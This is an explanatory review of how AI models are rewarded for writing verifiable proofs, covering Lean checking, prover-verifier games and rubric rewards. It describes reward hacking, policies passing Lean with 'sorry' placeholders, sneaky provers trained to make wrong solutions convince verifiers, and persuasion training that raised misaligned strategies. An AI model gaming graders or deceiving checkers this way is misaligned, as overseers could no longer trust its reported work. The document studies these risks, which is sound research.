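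Qu and colleagues found no clear evidence of reward hacking. They don't regard this solution as deliberate hacking, because other models often attempted similar calculations on the problem. But the evaluator was checking marks from Gemini 3 Pro, and the policy had been trained on marks from GPT-OSS-20B. A policy that had learned to exploit GPT-OSS-20B might write proofs that get undeserved marks from GPT-OSS-20B but not from Gemini. Researchers could check for this by having both models mark the same proofs and asking experts to read the ones that GPT-OSS-20B rated much higher than Gemini did.

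The sample is also too small to estimate how often Gemini accepts a bad proof. Judging by the evaluator's notes, Gemini gave full marks to about eight of the scaffold's solutions. The evaluator didn't fully check one of them, a long coordinate calculation, and decided to "simply trust the LLM judge". Of the other seven, only the geometry proof was bad, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 50%.

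In every disagreement the evaluator describes, either Gemini or the marking scheme was too generous. For example, ProofBench's scheme for problem 6 of the 2025 IMO gives a point for restating the problem in terms of permutations, which the evaluator considered trivial. Still, the notes come from one person, who belonged to the team and apparently knew which model had written each proof. They are reasonable evidence about conspicuous features such as layout and heavy computation, but the judgements about readability would be more convincing if a second reader who didn't know which model wrote each proof agreed with them.

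### Did the style come from imitation or the reward?

QED-Nano could have learned its explicit style in either stage of training. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier gave its top mark only to proofs that justify every step, so the proofs QED-Nano imitated were probably explicit already. The reward also favored explicit proofs, because GPT-OSS-20B is instructed to credit intermediate claims only if the proof justifies them, and the marking schemes list steps that a proof should contain.

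Some evidence favours imitation. The proof the team prints from the standalone model opens with the heading "Solution", which DeepSeek's format reward required and the printed marking schemes don't mention. Most of the improvement on IMO-ProofBench also came during the imitation stage, as one would expect if that stage taught the model how to set out a proof. But the scores don't separate better presentation from better mathematics.

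With DeepSeek's scaffold, QED-Nano ended its solution to the functional equation with a self-evaluation and gave itself a score of 1. The evaluator attributes this to the scaffold's prompt, which asks for a self-evaluation. Without the scaffold, the model's proof of the same result had no self-evaluation.

The cause of the preference for computation in geometry is harder to identify. Qu and colleagues suggest that current reinforcement learning methods in general favour this kind of reasoning over elegant structural insights. Marking schemes can't be the only cause, since they saw other models take similar approaches, and OpenAI's experimental model also turned problem 2 of the 2025 IMO into hundreds of lines of equations.

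The team already has the models needed for a better test: the original Qwen model and versions of it trained with reinforcement learning alone, imitation alone, or both. Readers could compare the layout and explicitness of the proofs without knowing which model wrote each one. If the imitation-only proofs have QED-Nano's style and the reinforcement-only proofs don't, the style came from DeepSeekMath-V2. If both have it, either stage was enough to produce it.

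## Machine-checked steps and proofs too long to read

QED-Nano's grader and DeepSeek's verifier are language models, and either can accept a false step in a well-written proof. Lean checks only the logic, so good writing has no effect on it. Two projects from 2026, PRoSFI and LeanPRM, use this kind of mechanical check to train models that reason in ordinary prose.

### What Lean checks

Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, tests each step against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. But the kernel doesn't check whether that statement is the one the mathematician meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that there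 are infinitely many primes and writes "for every number $n$ there is a prime $p$", forgetting to add that $p$ must be larger than $n$. Lean will accept a one-line proof that uses $p = 2$ every time. To catch the mistake, a person has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it.

A Lean proof can also differ from the prose proof it is supposed to check. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows this with a wrong proof that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \ge -1$. The proof wrongly factorises $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and claims that both factors are nonnegative, although $x-1$ is negative when $x < 1$. The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, but it used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a valid proof.

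If a developer rewarded prose proofs whenever a language model could turn them into valid Lean, this proof would earn the full reward. The reward would depend on whether the theorem is true and the translator can prove it, and much less on the policy's own argument. A final-answer check has a similar weakness.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. That result covers every possible text, so it doesn't show how often translations of real proofs go wrong.

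### PRoSFI: a formal version of each step

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) present a method called PRoSFI in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*. The policy writes the formal steps itself, so there is no separate translator to repair its mistakes. The policy is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 769 logic puzzles from a synthetic dataset called ProverQA. Each puzzle gives its premises in both English and formal notation, so the policy doesn't have to formalise the problem.

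In one puzzle, the relevant premises are:

- $h_1$: If Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect.
- $h_3$: Hattie has moral courage.
- $h_4$: Everyone who has moral courage stands up for their principles.

The policy has to decide whether "Hattie does not gain community respect" is true. It first reasons in prose between one pair of tags. It then lists its steps between a second pair in JSON, a standard format for structured data, with four fields per step. The trained model listed two steps, shown here with the formulas put into words.

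| Identifier | Depends on | Conclusion | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | $h_3$, $h_4$ | Hattie stands up for her principles | Universal instantiation + modus ponens |
| h_goal_false | $h_1$, s1 | It is false that Hattie does not gain respect | Modus ponens |

A step can have at most four dependencies, and the last step must match one of the answer options. A program turns each step into a small problem of its own: does the conclusion follow from the listed dependencies? A formal prover such as Lean or Z3 then tries to confirm that it does. The whole response earns one of four rewards:

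- 1.0 if the answer is right and the prover verifies every step
- 0.3 if the answer is right but the prover fails to verify some step
- 0.1 if the format is right but the answer is wrong
- 0 if the format is wrong

This reward enforces only some of the prompt's requirements. The prompt requires exactly one inference per step, but the first step above combines two rules, and the second adds a double negation that its rule doesn't cover. The published reward procedure doesn't appear to check the rule's name either, and a step passes if its conclusion follows from its dependencies.

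The gap between rewards of 0.3 and 1.0 matters most once the policy gets nearly every answer right. Suppose all eight attempts in a GRPO group reach the right answer and the prover fully verifies two of them. A reward based only on the answer would score all eight the same, but under PRoSFI the two verified attempts get advantages of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58.

Chen and colleagues compared PRoSFI with a reward for final answers and with a version in which the policy had to write full Lean proofs. The table gives percentages for the hard puzzles in ProverQA and for an extra set of 128 harder ones. "Sound" means the answer was right and another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the reasoning as valid.

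| Training | Hard: right answer | Hard: sound | Extra: right answer | Extra: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
| Full Lean proofs | 92.3 | 33.1 | 83.2 | 10.5 |
| PRoSFI | 93.0 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 56.1 |

The model trained on final answers often reached them by bad logic. In one case it treated "not self-centered" as the same as "selfless", which the premises didn't justify. PRoSFI more than tripled the share of sound solutions on the hard puzzles without reducing the share of right answers.

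Full Lean proofs were too difficult for a model of this size. Only 13.8% of its outputs on the hard puzzles earned the top reward, and the proofs that compiled were mostly a single call to an automated tactic, with little connection to the prose. Chen and colleagues write that this version did worse than the final-answer baseline on both answers and soundness, but in their own figures this is true only for the extra set. On the hard puzzles, it did slightly better on answers and 11 points better on soundness.

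The prover checks the list of steps, not the prose before it. Training reinforces whatever prose preceded a verified list, but the list can omit part of the reasoning, so a perfect reward doesn't guarantee a sound explanation. The researchers checked by hand whether GPT-OSS-120B had judged ten PRoSFI outputs properly. It had been slightly too strict, but five of the ten did contain an invalid deduction. Ten outputs are too few to contradict the table, though the result is a reason not to treat the 76% as exact.

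PRoSFI also helped with puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, raising the share of sound solutions from 47.9% to 80.9% on puzzles with eight islanders. In both datasets, however, automatic tools can easily settle most individual steps. By contrast, one sentence of an olympiad proof may need many lines of Lean, and most olympiad problems don't come with premises in formal notation.

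### LeanPRM: Lean as the source of labels

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to harder mathematics by using Lean only to label training examples. The trained verifier takes prose as input and is never given a formal proof.

To make the examples, a Claude model receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps, each pairing a sentence of prose with the line of Lean that carries it out. The model doesn't see Lean's response, because it would then correct the mistakes the researchers want to collect. Lean checks the lines in order. Every step before the first failure counts as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as incorrect. A second call to a language model then decides whether the failure was mathematical or only syntactic. It can patch the syntax once but must not change the mathematics, which rules out the kind of repair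 GPT-6 Astra made to the wrong factorisation. The final dataset has 10,634 proofs and 152,005 steps, all labelled automatically.

The verifier marks each step correct or incorrect and then gives an overall verdict. For a proof that contains an error, its reward is

$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,V.$$

$R_c$ is the share of correct steps that the verifier marks correct, $R_i$ is the share of incorrect steps that it marks incorrect, and $V$ is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. (If either kind of step is absent, its share counts as 1.) The paper's example is a six-step proof whose last two steps are incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 6 has $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 1/2$. Its verdict of "incorrect" is right, so $V = 1$ and it earns $0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65$. The table adds other responses to the same proof.

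| Steps flagged | $R_c$ | $R_i$ | $V$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 0.825 |
| 6 only | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.65 |
| All six | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the two shares stops the verifier from earning much by giving every step the same label. In this proof, flagging the error one step too early lowers the reward by 0.175, and flagging it one step too late lowers the reward by 0.35, because there are twice as many correct steps as incorrect ones. An early flag therefore loses little reward when the error comes late in a long proof, but flagging an error in a fully correct proof loses the whole reward.

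After training, a 4-billion-parameter verifier labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 held-out proofs, up from 48.2%. The same model trained on PRM800K, a large collection of steps labelled by people, reached 60.3%. The held-out proofs came from the same process as the training data, so olympiad proofs marked by people are a better test. On those, the verifier's accuracy, averaged over right and wrong proofs, rose from 53.8% to 66.4%. Guessing would score 50%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4% without special training.

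The verifier was less useful for choosing between proofs. Given 16 proofs of one problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. GRPO also depends on comparing attempts at the same problem, so the verifier may not work well as a reward. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues leave that use to future work.

Lean's rejections are much less informative than its acceptances. For example, a sound step fails if the model gets the name of a library theorem wrong. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5 audit a sample without seeing the labels, it disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. They then removed the types of failure that came mostly from the formal code, but in the two largest types that remained, the auditor still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. A verifier trained on these labels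 will plausibly reject some sound steps, which would reward a policy trained against it for justifying more than a reader needs.

Proofs that Lean accepts also need checking, because Lean will compile a file that contains `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. The researchers found a `sorry` in one training proof that they had labelled correct. A developer who used Lean as a reward without checking for the placeholder would soon have a policy that wrote `sorry` instead of proofs.

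Pairing each sentence with a line of Lean also produces some strange prose. The first sentence of one held-out proof states a plan to "reason classically", because the first Lean command is `classical`. A training proof includes a sentence about splitting the goal into two parts, which is what the command `constructor` does. A filter removes words such as "tactic" and "compiler", but the sentences still follow the code's order and level of detail. Correct and incorrect proofs both have this form, so the labels do not reward the verifier for preferring it. The verifier may still be less accurate on proofs written in ordinary paragraphs, which were not in its training data.

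### The long proofs of 2026

In February 2026, the First Proof test set ten research problems for publicly available models. The models produced proofs of all ten, and two were correct. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Terence Tao explains that bad writing used to warn referees of bad mathematics, because terrible mathematicians were also terrible writers who emphasised the wrong things. "AI has broken that signal," he says, because its proofs look convincing whether they are right or wrong. Tao thinks requiring models to write in a formal language would in principle solve most of the problem.

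OpenAI has machine-checked proofs for only some of its results. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model that had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others, leaving 719. A company representative said that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

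Lean would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign, but a model translating the manuscript into Lean might correct the sign and leave the error in the prose.

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, has a similar mismatch. OpenAI released the proof in September in both prose and Lean, and Bastounis and colleagues found that the two versions use different arguments in places. In one lemma, the paper controls $m$ derivatives of a solution by using $m+4$ derivatives of the input, whereas the closest Lean theorem needs $m+5$. The Lean bound is weaker, so it doesn't confirm the one in the paper, and a referee still needs to check the prose proof. The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its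 models may have found two distinct proofs.

The main dispute over the Yang–Mills proof is about its formal statement. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that the theory exists as a mathematical object and predicts no massless particles. In October OpenAI announced a proof of existence only, with 1,147 pages of prose and about a million lines of Lean. A committee of five physicists compared the formal statement with the problem and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Mint quotes its members as saying that they "do not claim to fully understand" the prose.

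The committee first kept the prose private, then released it later in November after complaints. Peter Woit, a persistent critic of the announcement, notes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the published assessments mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the claims in the prose. His more serious objection, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, is that OpenAI proved a "weak-existence (compactness)" result, which the official description of the prize problem excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. A compactness argument shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but may reveal very little about the limit itself.

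If Woit is right about the exclusion, Lean has verified a true theorem that doesn't solve even the existence half of the prize problem. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, calls the proof a "very important milestone", but his comment doesn't address Woit's point. More checking by Lean can't settle the disagreement, because it is about which theorem the problem requires.

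The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was much easier to match with its formal statement. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. But nobody has to read all of it to know what it proves. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, has its own statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it, as IBTimes' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

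The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof the next day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. They also worked from an inert export of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code. These precautions make sense whenever a model might have produced a proof by exploiting a bug in the checker. As of early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute hadn't decided whether to award its prize, and no human fully understood the argument.

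OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the rewards they used to train the models behind these proofs. For the October manuscripts, OpenAI also withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports. So outsiders can't tell whether Lean was used in training or only to check the finished proofs. A reward based only on Lean's acceptance would give a short, clear proof no advantage over a sprawling one, so it could well produce proofs like these. But hard theorems may simply need long proofs. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases, and training a model for that would require a grader that can judge whether a reader could follow the proof.

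## Prover-verifier games: training a strong model to convince a weak checker

OpenAI had already tried in 2024, on much easier problems, to train a model to write mathematics that readers can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used a weak model as a stand-in for a human reader and trained a much stronger one to write solutions that the weak model could check. They call reasoning *legible* if it is clear and easy to check. The purpose of the training was to shape the style of the output, which was a by-product of the reward in most of the systems described so far.

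The problems came from a public dataset of grade-school word problems, with about 100,000 synthetic ones added. Each has a single numerical answer that a program can check.

### Right answers that people couldn't check

As a baseline, the researchers rewarded the strong model only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each question in several ways, which made its solutions longer. Later in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right. Rewarding only the answer can evidently produce strange prose. This gives some support to the view that OpenAI's odd olympiad proofs in 2025 could have arisen without an unusual grader, although those proofs were clipped rather than rambling like these solutions.

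Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on questions that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a reader most needs to catch mistakes.

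### Helpful and sneaky provers

In a *prover-verifier game*, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker one (the verifier) scores them. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier had used roughly a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The same prover played two roles, depending on its prompt. The *helpful prover* earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the *sneaky prover* earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Training goes in rounds:

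1. The researchers collect solutions from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong.
2. They train the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, so that it scores the right one above the wrong one.
3. They train the prover in both roles against this verifier, using a separate half of the problems.
4. They add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's data, reset both models to their original weights and start again.

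A trick that fools the verifier in one round becomes training data in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at that problem in the same role, the attempt itself included. The reward that worked best was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer does not fit the role} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

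A solution fits the helpful role if its answer is right and the sneaky role if its answer is wrong. The table shows the reward for four solutions, calculated from invented scores.

| Score relative to average | Answer | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | Right | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| +0.4 | Wrong | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| −0.3 | Right | −1 | −1 |
| −0.9 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

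The reward penalizes the helpful prover more for a correct solution that the verifier scores below average than for a wrong solution that the verifier scores moderately well. Kirchner and colleagues chose to prioritize convincingness over correctness because it made training work better.

They also tried the opposite priority, which gave the provers the verifier's score if the answer fitted the role and a fixed −2 if it didn't. The two provers then settled into different styles, and a tiny classifier could tell them apart throughout training. Because one style mostly comes with right answers, a verifier can predict correctness from style and learn little about the mathematics. With the preferred reward, the classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last.

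The verifier's size also mattered. With a verifier at a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover filled its solutions with phrases about introducing "useful notations". A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers hadn't tuned the settings for these two sizes, so the limits may not be sharp. Between these sizes, larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack them, verifiers at a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack after the initial round, within the 8,000 steps allowed. Two of the three kinds of attack succeeded until round 4 against verifiers at a thousandth of the prover's compute.

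### What the game did to the writing

In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. The starting model answered in two sentences of about 20 words that Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. After one round of the game, the model's solution was about 90 words long, because it named each quantity before calculating it and repeated the relevant part of the problem before each multiplication. By round 5, the solution was about 70 words long, with the same three steps in shorter sentences.

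The verifier may not be the only cause of the added detail. The researchers prompted the trained prover with an instruction to explain every step, whereas they prompted the starting model with a few worked examples. The prompt stayed the same between rounds 1 and 5, so the change over those rounds is better evidence of what the verifier rewarded.

The sneaky prover's early solutions were crude. One that scored highly discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" instead of calculating how many glasses were left. On the Shawna problem, the round 1 solution was correct until it multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. The round 3 solution multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, making Shawna 15 and her father 75. Every multiplication in it is right, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the mistake.

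GPT-4's ratings of short portions of the sneaky solutions fit this pattern: the average portion became more valid over the rounds, while the worst portion stayed bad. But not every late solution was subtle, since one from round 3 counted only 11 days in November.

### The human checks and the legibility tax

The main human test involved 75 people and 15,983 judgements. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and didn't learn which judgements were correct. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster as the rounds went on, and by the end they judged them as well as the starting model's. The game therefore preserved legibility while the prover's accuracy rose, but didn't improve it. The starting model had trained on human-written derivations, which probably helped its legibility.

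The human evidence on the sneaky prover comes from a smaller pilot with ten people and a one-minute limit. Their accuracy fell in later rounds, as expected if errors that fool a small model also fool people. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused some of the fall. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

The *legibility tax* is the accuracy a model loses when its developer trains it to write checkable solutions as well as reach correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the 2024 model reached about 60% accuracy after the game and 80% after training for correctness alone, a tax of 20 percentage points. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the improvement from training for correctness alone, which implies that the starting model's accuracy was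 about 40%.

Part of this tax may come from the experiment's design. The prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, so pressure to explain clearly also restricted how it could reason. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the first model's reasoning into a readable justification. A current reasoning model could in principle do both, reasoning freely before it answers and giving the readable justification in its answer.

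### Kim and Lee's translator

Kim and Lee tested this suggestion. They trained a *solver* for correct answers alone and then froze it. A second model, the *translator*, reads the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check. The solver and the translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from 2023. The verifier started from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.

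The translator also plays two roles. The faithful translator has to end with the solver's answer, right or wrong. The sneaky translator has to end with a wrong answer, and its prompt includes the right answer so that it can avoid giving it. In both roles, a translation earns −2 if its answer doesn't fit the role or its verifier score is below average. A sneaky translation that scores above average earns its score, normalised within the group. A faithful one earns its score if the solver was right and loses that amount if the solver was wrong.

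| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. In the ordinary game, the tax was nearly 35 points, much more than in OpenAI's experiment, but Kim and Lee used different models, a different optimiser and a different verifier loss. They also point out that their single prover had no room to reason before writing its solution. Giving it that room might have removed much of the tax without a separate translator.

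It is much less clear whether the translations are easier to check, because Kim and Lee ran no human test. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and they give an example about a library that lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today. The total is $42 + 126 = 168$. Before training, the faithful translator showed this addition. After eight rounds, it calculated the 126 books for today and then wrote "Answer: 168" without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution from the same round has the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. A reader would find the wrong solution easier to follow, because its answer matches its last calculation.

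One example doesn't show how often this happens, but the reward allows it. Faithfulness depends only on the final answer, so a translator can drop a necessary step without losing reward unless the verifier's score falls. If a small verifier can do the missing addition itself, its score may not fall.

Training also slightly favours making the solver's mistakes look convincing, although it favours convincing translations of right answers far more strongly. With four translations per group, a normalised score can't exceed about 1.7, so even the most convincing translation of a wrong answer loses less than the 2 points deducted for one with a below-average score. The solver is wrong on 43% of the test problems, and a useful translator would make those errors easy to see.

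### What would replace the answer key for proofs?

The 2024 game uses the answer key to label the verifier's training data and to check whether each prover wrote the kind of solution it was assigned, correct or incorrect. Long proofs can't be checked against an answer key, so someone would have to label them, as experts did at first for DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also uses expert judgements to train a verifier of advanced proofs, with another grader rewarding the verifier's analyses for agreeing with those judgements. The trained verifier checks each proof eight times, and the system accepts the proof only if it passes all eight checks. Like DeepSeek's repeated analyses, this catches errors that a single check would often miss. But if each check had an independent 5% chance of rejecting a correct proof, about a third of correct proofs would be rejected.

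A sneaky prover would look for errors that all eight readings miss. Its proofs would be a harder test than ordinary wrong proofs, but experts would have to keep marking them. If a stronger model marked them instead, its mistakes would become labels, as can happen with DeepSeek's automatic labelling, and the helpful prover would be rewarded for wrong proofs that the stronger model accepts.

Developers could get some wrong proofs without anyone marking them by asking the sneaky prover to prove false statements, such as theorems with a necessary condition removed, because every proof of a false statement is wrong. But the verifier might learn to recognise false statements instead of flawed reasoning, so its training data would also need to include flawed proofs of true theorems.

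A weak model may also be unable to check a proof, however clearly a stronger model writes it. Each step of a school math problem takes only a little arithmetic, but a step in a proof may depend on a theorem that the verifier can't apply. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of their game ends with a prover that is always correct and convincing, and a verifier that rejects every wrong solution. But their proof allows the verifier to be any function, including a perfect judge, so it doesn't account for the weakness that makes the game necessary.

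Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, study games in which the verifier can ask questions. They show that an equilibrium of the original one-message game, proposed in 2021, doesn't guarantee a reliable proof system once the game's restrictive assumptions are relaxed. In theory, a verifier that exchanges many messages with a prover can check a much wider class of problems than one that reads a single message. For a long proof, it could ask about a doubtful lemma instead of requiring the prover to explain every line in advance. But the theory doesn't guarantee that a neural network trained as a verifier will learn to ask good questions.

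### Learning to persuade

A developer without an answer key might reward the prover for the verifier's score alone. Kirchner and colleagues tried this too, although they still used true answers to retrain the verifier between rounds. They ran each round until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, which happened repeatedly as the prover found wrong solutions that scored highly. Retraining made the verifiers harder to exploit, and some eventually kept the prover's accuracy from falling that low for all 8,000 steps. In the flawed pilot, however, people judged the solutions no more accurately in later rounds.

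Persuasion experiments suggest that this risk extends beyond arithmetic. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that training models solely to change another model's beliefs substantially increased their use of several misaligned persuasion strategies, across different models and subjects. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained to persuade one Llama model also became more persuasive to Mistral and Qwen models.

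OpenAI's method depends on the same kind of transfer. Solutions written for a small verifier help people only if they and the verifier respond to similar features of the text. If those features include a confident tone or steps that look routine, training can make wrong proofs more convincing to people as well. The 2024 game limits this by using the true answers to penalize the helpful prover more for a wrong solution as the verifier's score for it rises above average. If the labels of which solutions are correct were unreliable, this protection would be weakest for the wrong proofs that look most correct.

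### Legibility on harder problems

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured legibility by giving weak models progressively longer portions of a stronger model's working and recording how often the weak models reached the right answer. The problems were competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 reasoning models, at 81%, but ranked 11th for how much its working helped the weak models. The overall correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was weaker than this example suggests, at −0.39. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the four most accurate models and ranked first for helpfulness.

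Weak models also judged the working of higher-ranked models more accurately. In mathematics, when one weak checker reported that a solution was wrong, it was more often right if the working came from a higher-ranked model (a rank correlation of about 0.9). In science, this benefit disappeared after the researchers accounted for length, probably because clear working can't supply facts that the checker doesn't know. The study tested the models' working rather than polished solutions, and it had no human readers.

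On problems that all 12 models solved, existing reward models' scores had almost no correlation with this kind of legibility, measured by how much the written steps helped a weak model. A developer who wants legible reasoning will probably have to reward it separately.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) proposes such a reward. The method cuts off the policy's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length, then has another model continue. The policy earns extra reward if that model reaches the right answer. According to Roytburg and colleagues, this improved the trained model's abilities, but the work didn't show an effect on legibility. The reward again needs an answer key, and a policy could earn it by stating the answer early instead of explaining the steps.

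## Rubric rewards in medicine and science

The prover-verifier game depends on an answer key, and most medical and scientific questions don't have one. Advice to a patient can be accurate but omit a vital warning, or cover everything but bury the important points in padding. For such questions, many developers now train with a separate rubric for each prompt. The method comes from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Researchers had previously used such rubrics mainly to test models.

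### How a rubric becomes a reward

Suppose a rubric has $k$ criteria with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the judge marks criterion $j$ as met and 0 if not. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

One prompt in the training data describes a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severely acidic blood, with a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a full correction would take $40 \times 65 \times 0.3 = 780$ mEq, but he should get only about 150 mEq at first because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table lists the seven criteria in shortened form, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used for each category in training.

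| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation of 780 mEq, then notes the safer dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 |
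| Avoids giving the full amount without mentioning the risks | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The weights add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of rapid correction, but shows no calculation, earns $(1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9)/5.3 = 0.49$. An answer that uses the formula and the patient's data correctly, then recommends all 780 mEq without a warning, earns $(1.0 + 0.7)/5.3 = 0.32$. This second answer meets only one of the fourth criterion's two parts. If the judge credits that criterion anyway, the reward rises to 0.45, close to the safer answer's 0.49.

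Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical prompts. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on 1-to-10 ratings that the judge gave without a rubric.

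In that version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating instead of using the weighted fraction. Gunjal and colleagues note that fixed weights can be brittle. The same judge, GPT-4o-mini, also marked the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain may reflect a better fit to that judge. The method's relative gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is less open to this objection.

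### The verifier's mistakes

The best evidence on what models learn from this kind of reward comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on the original method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each domain they did one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

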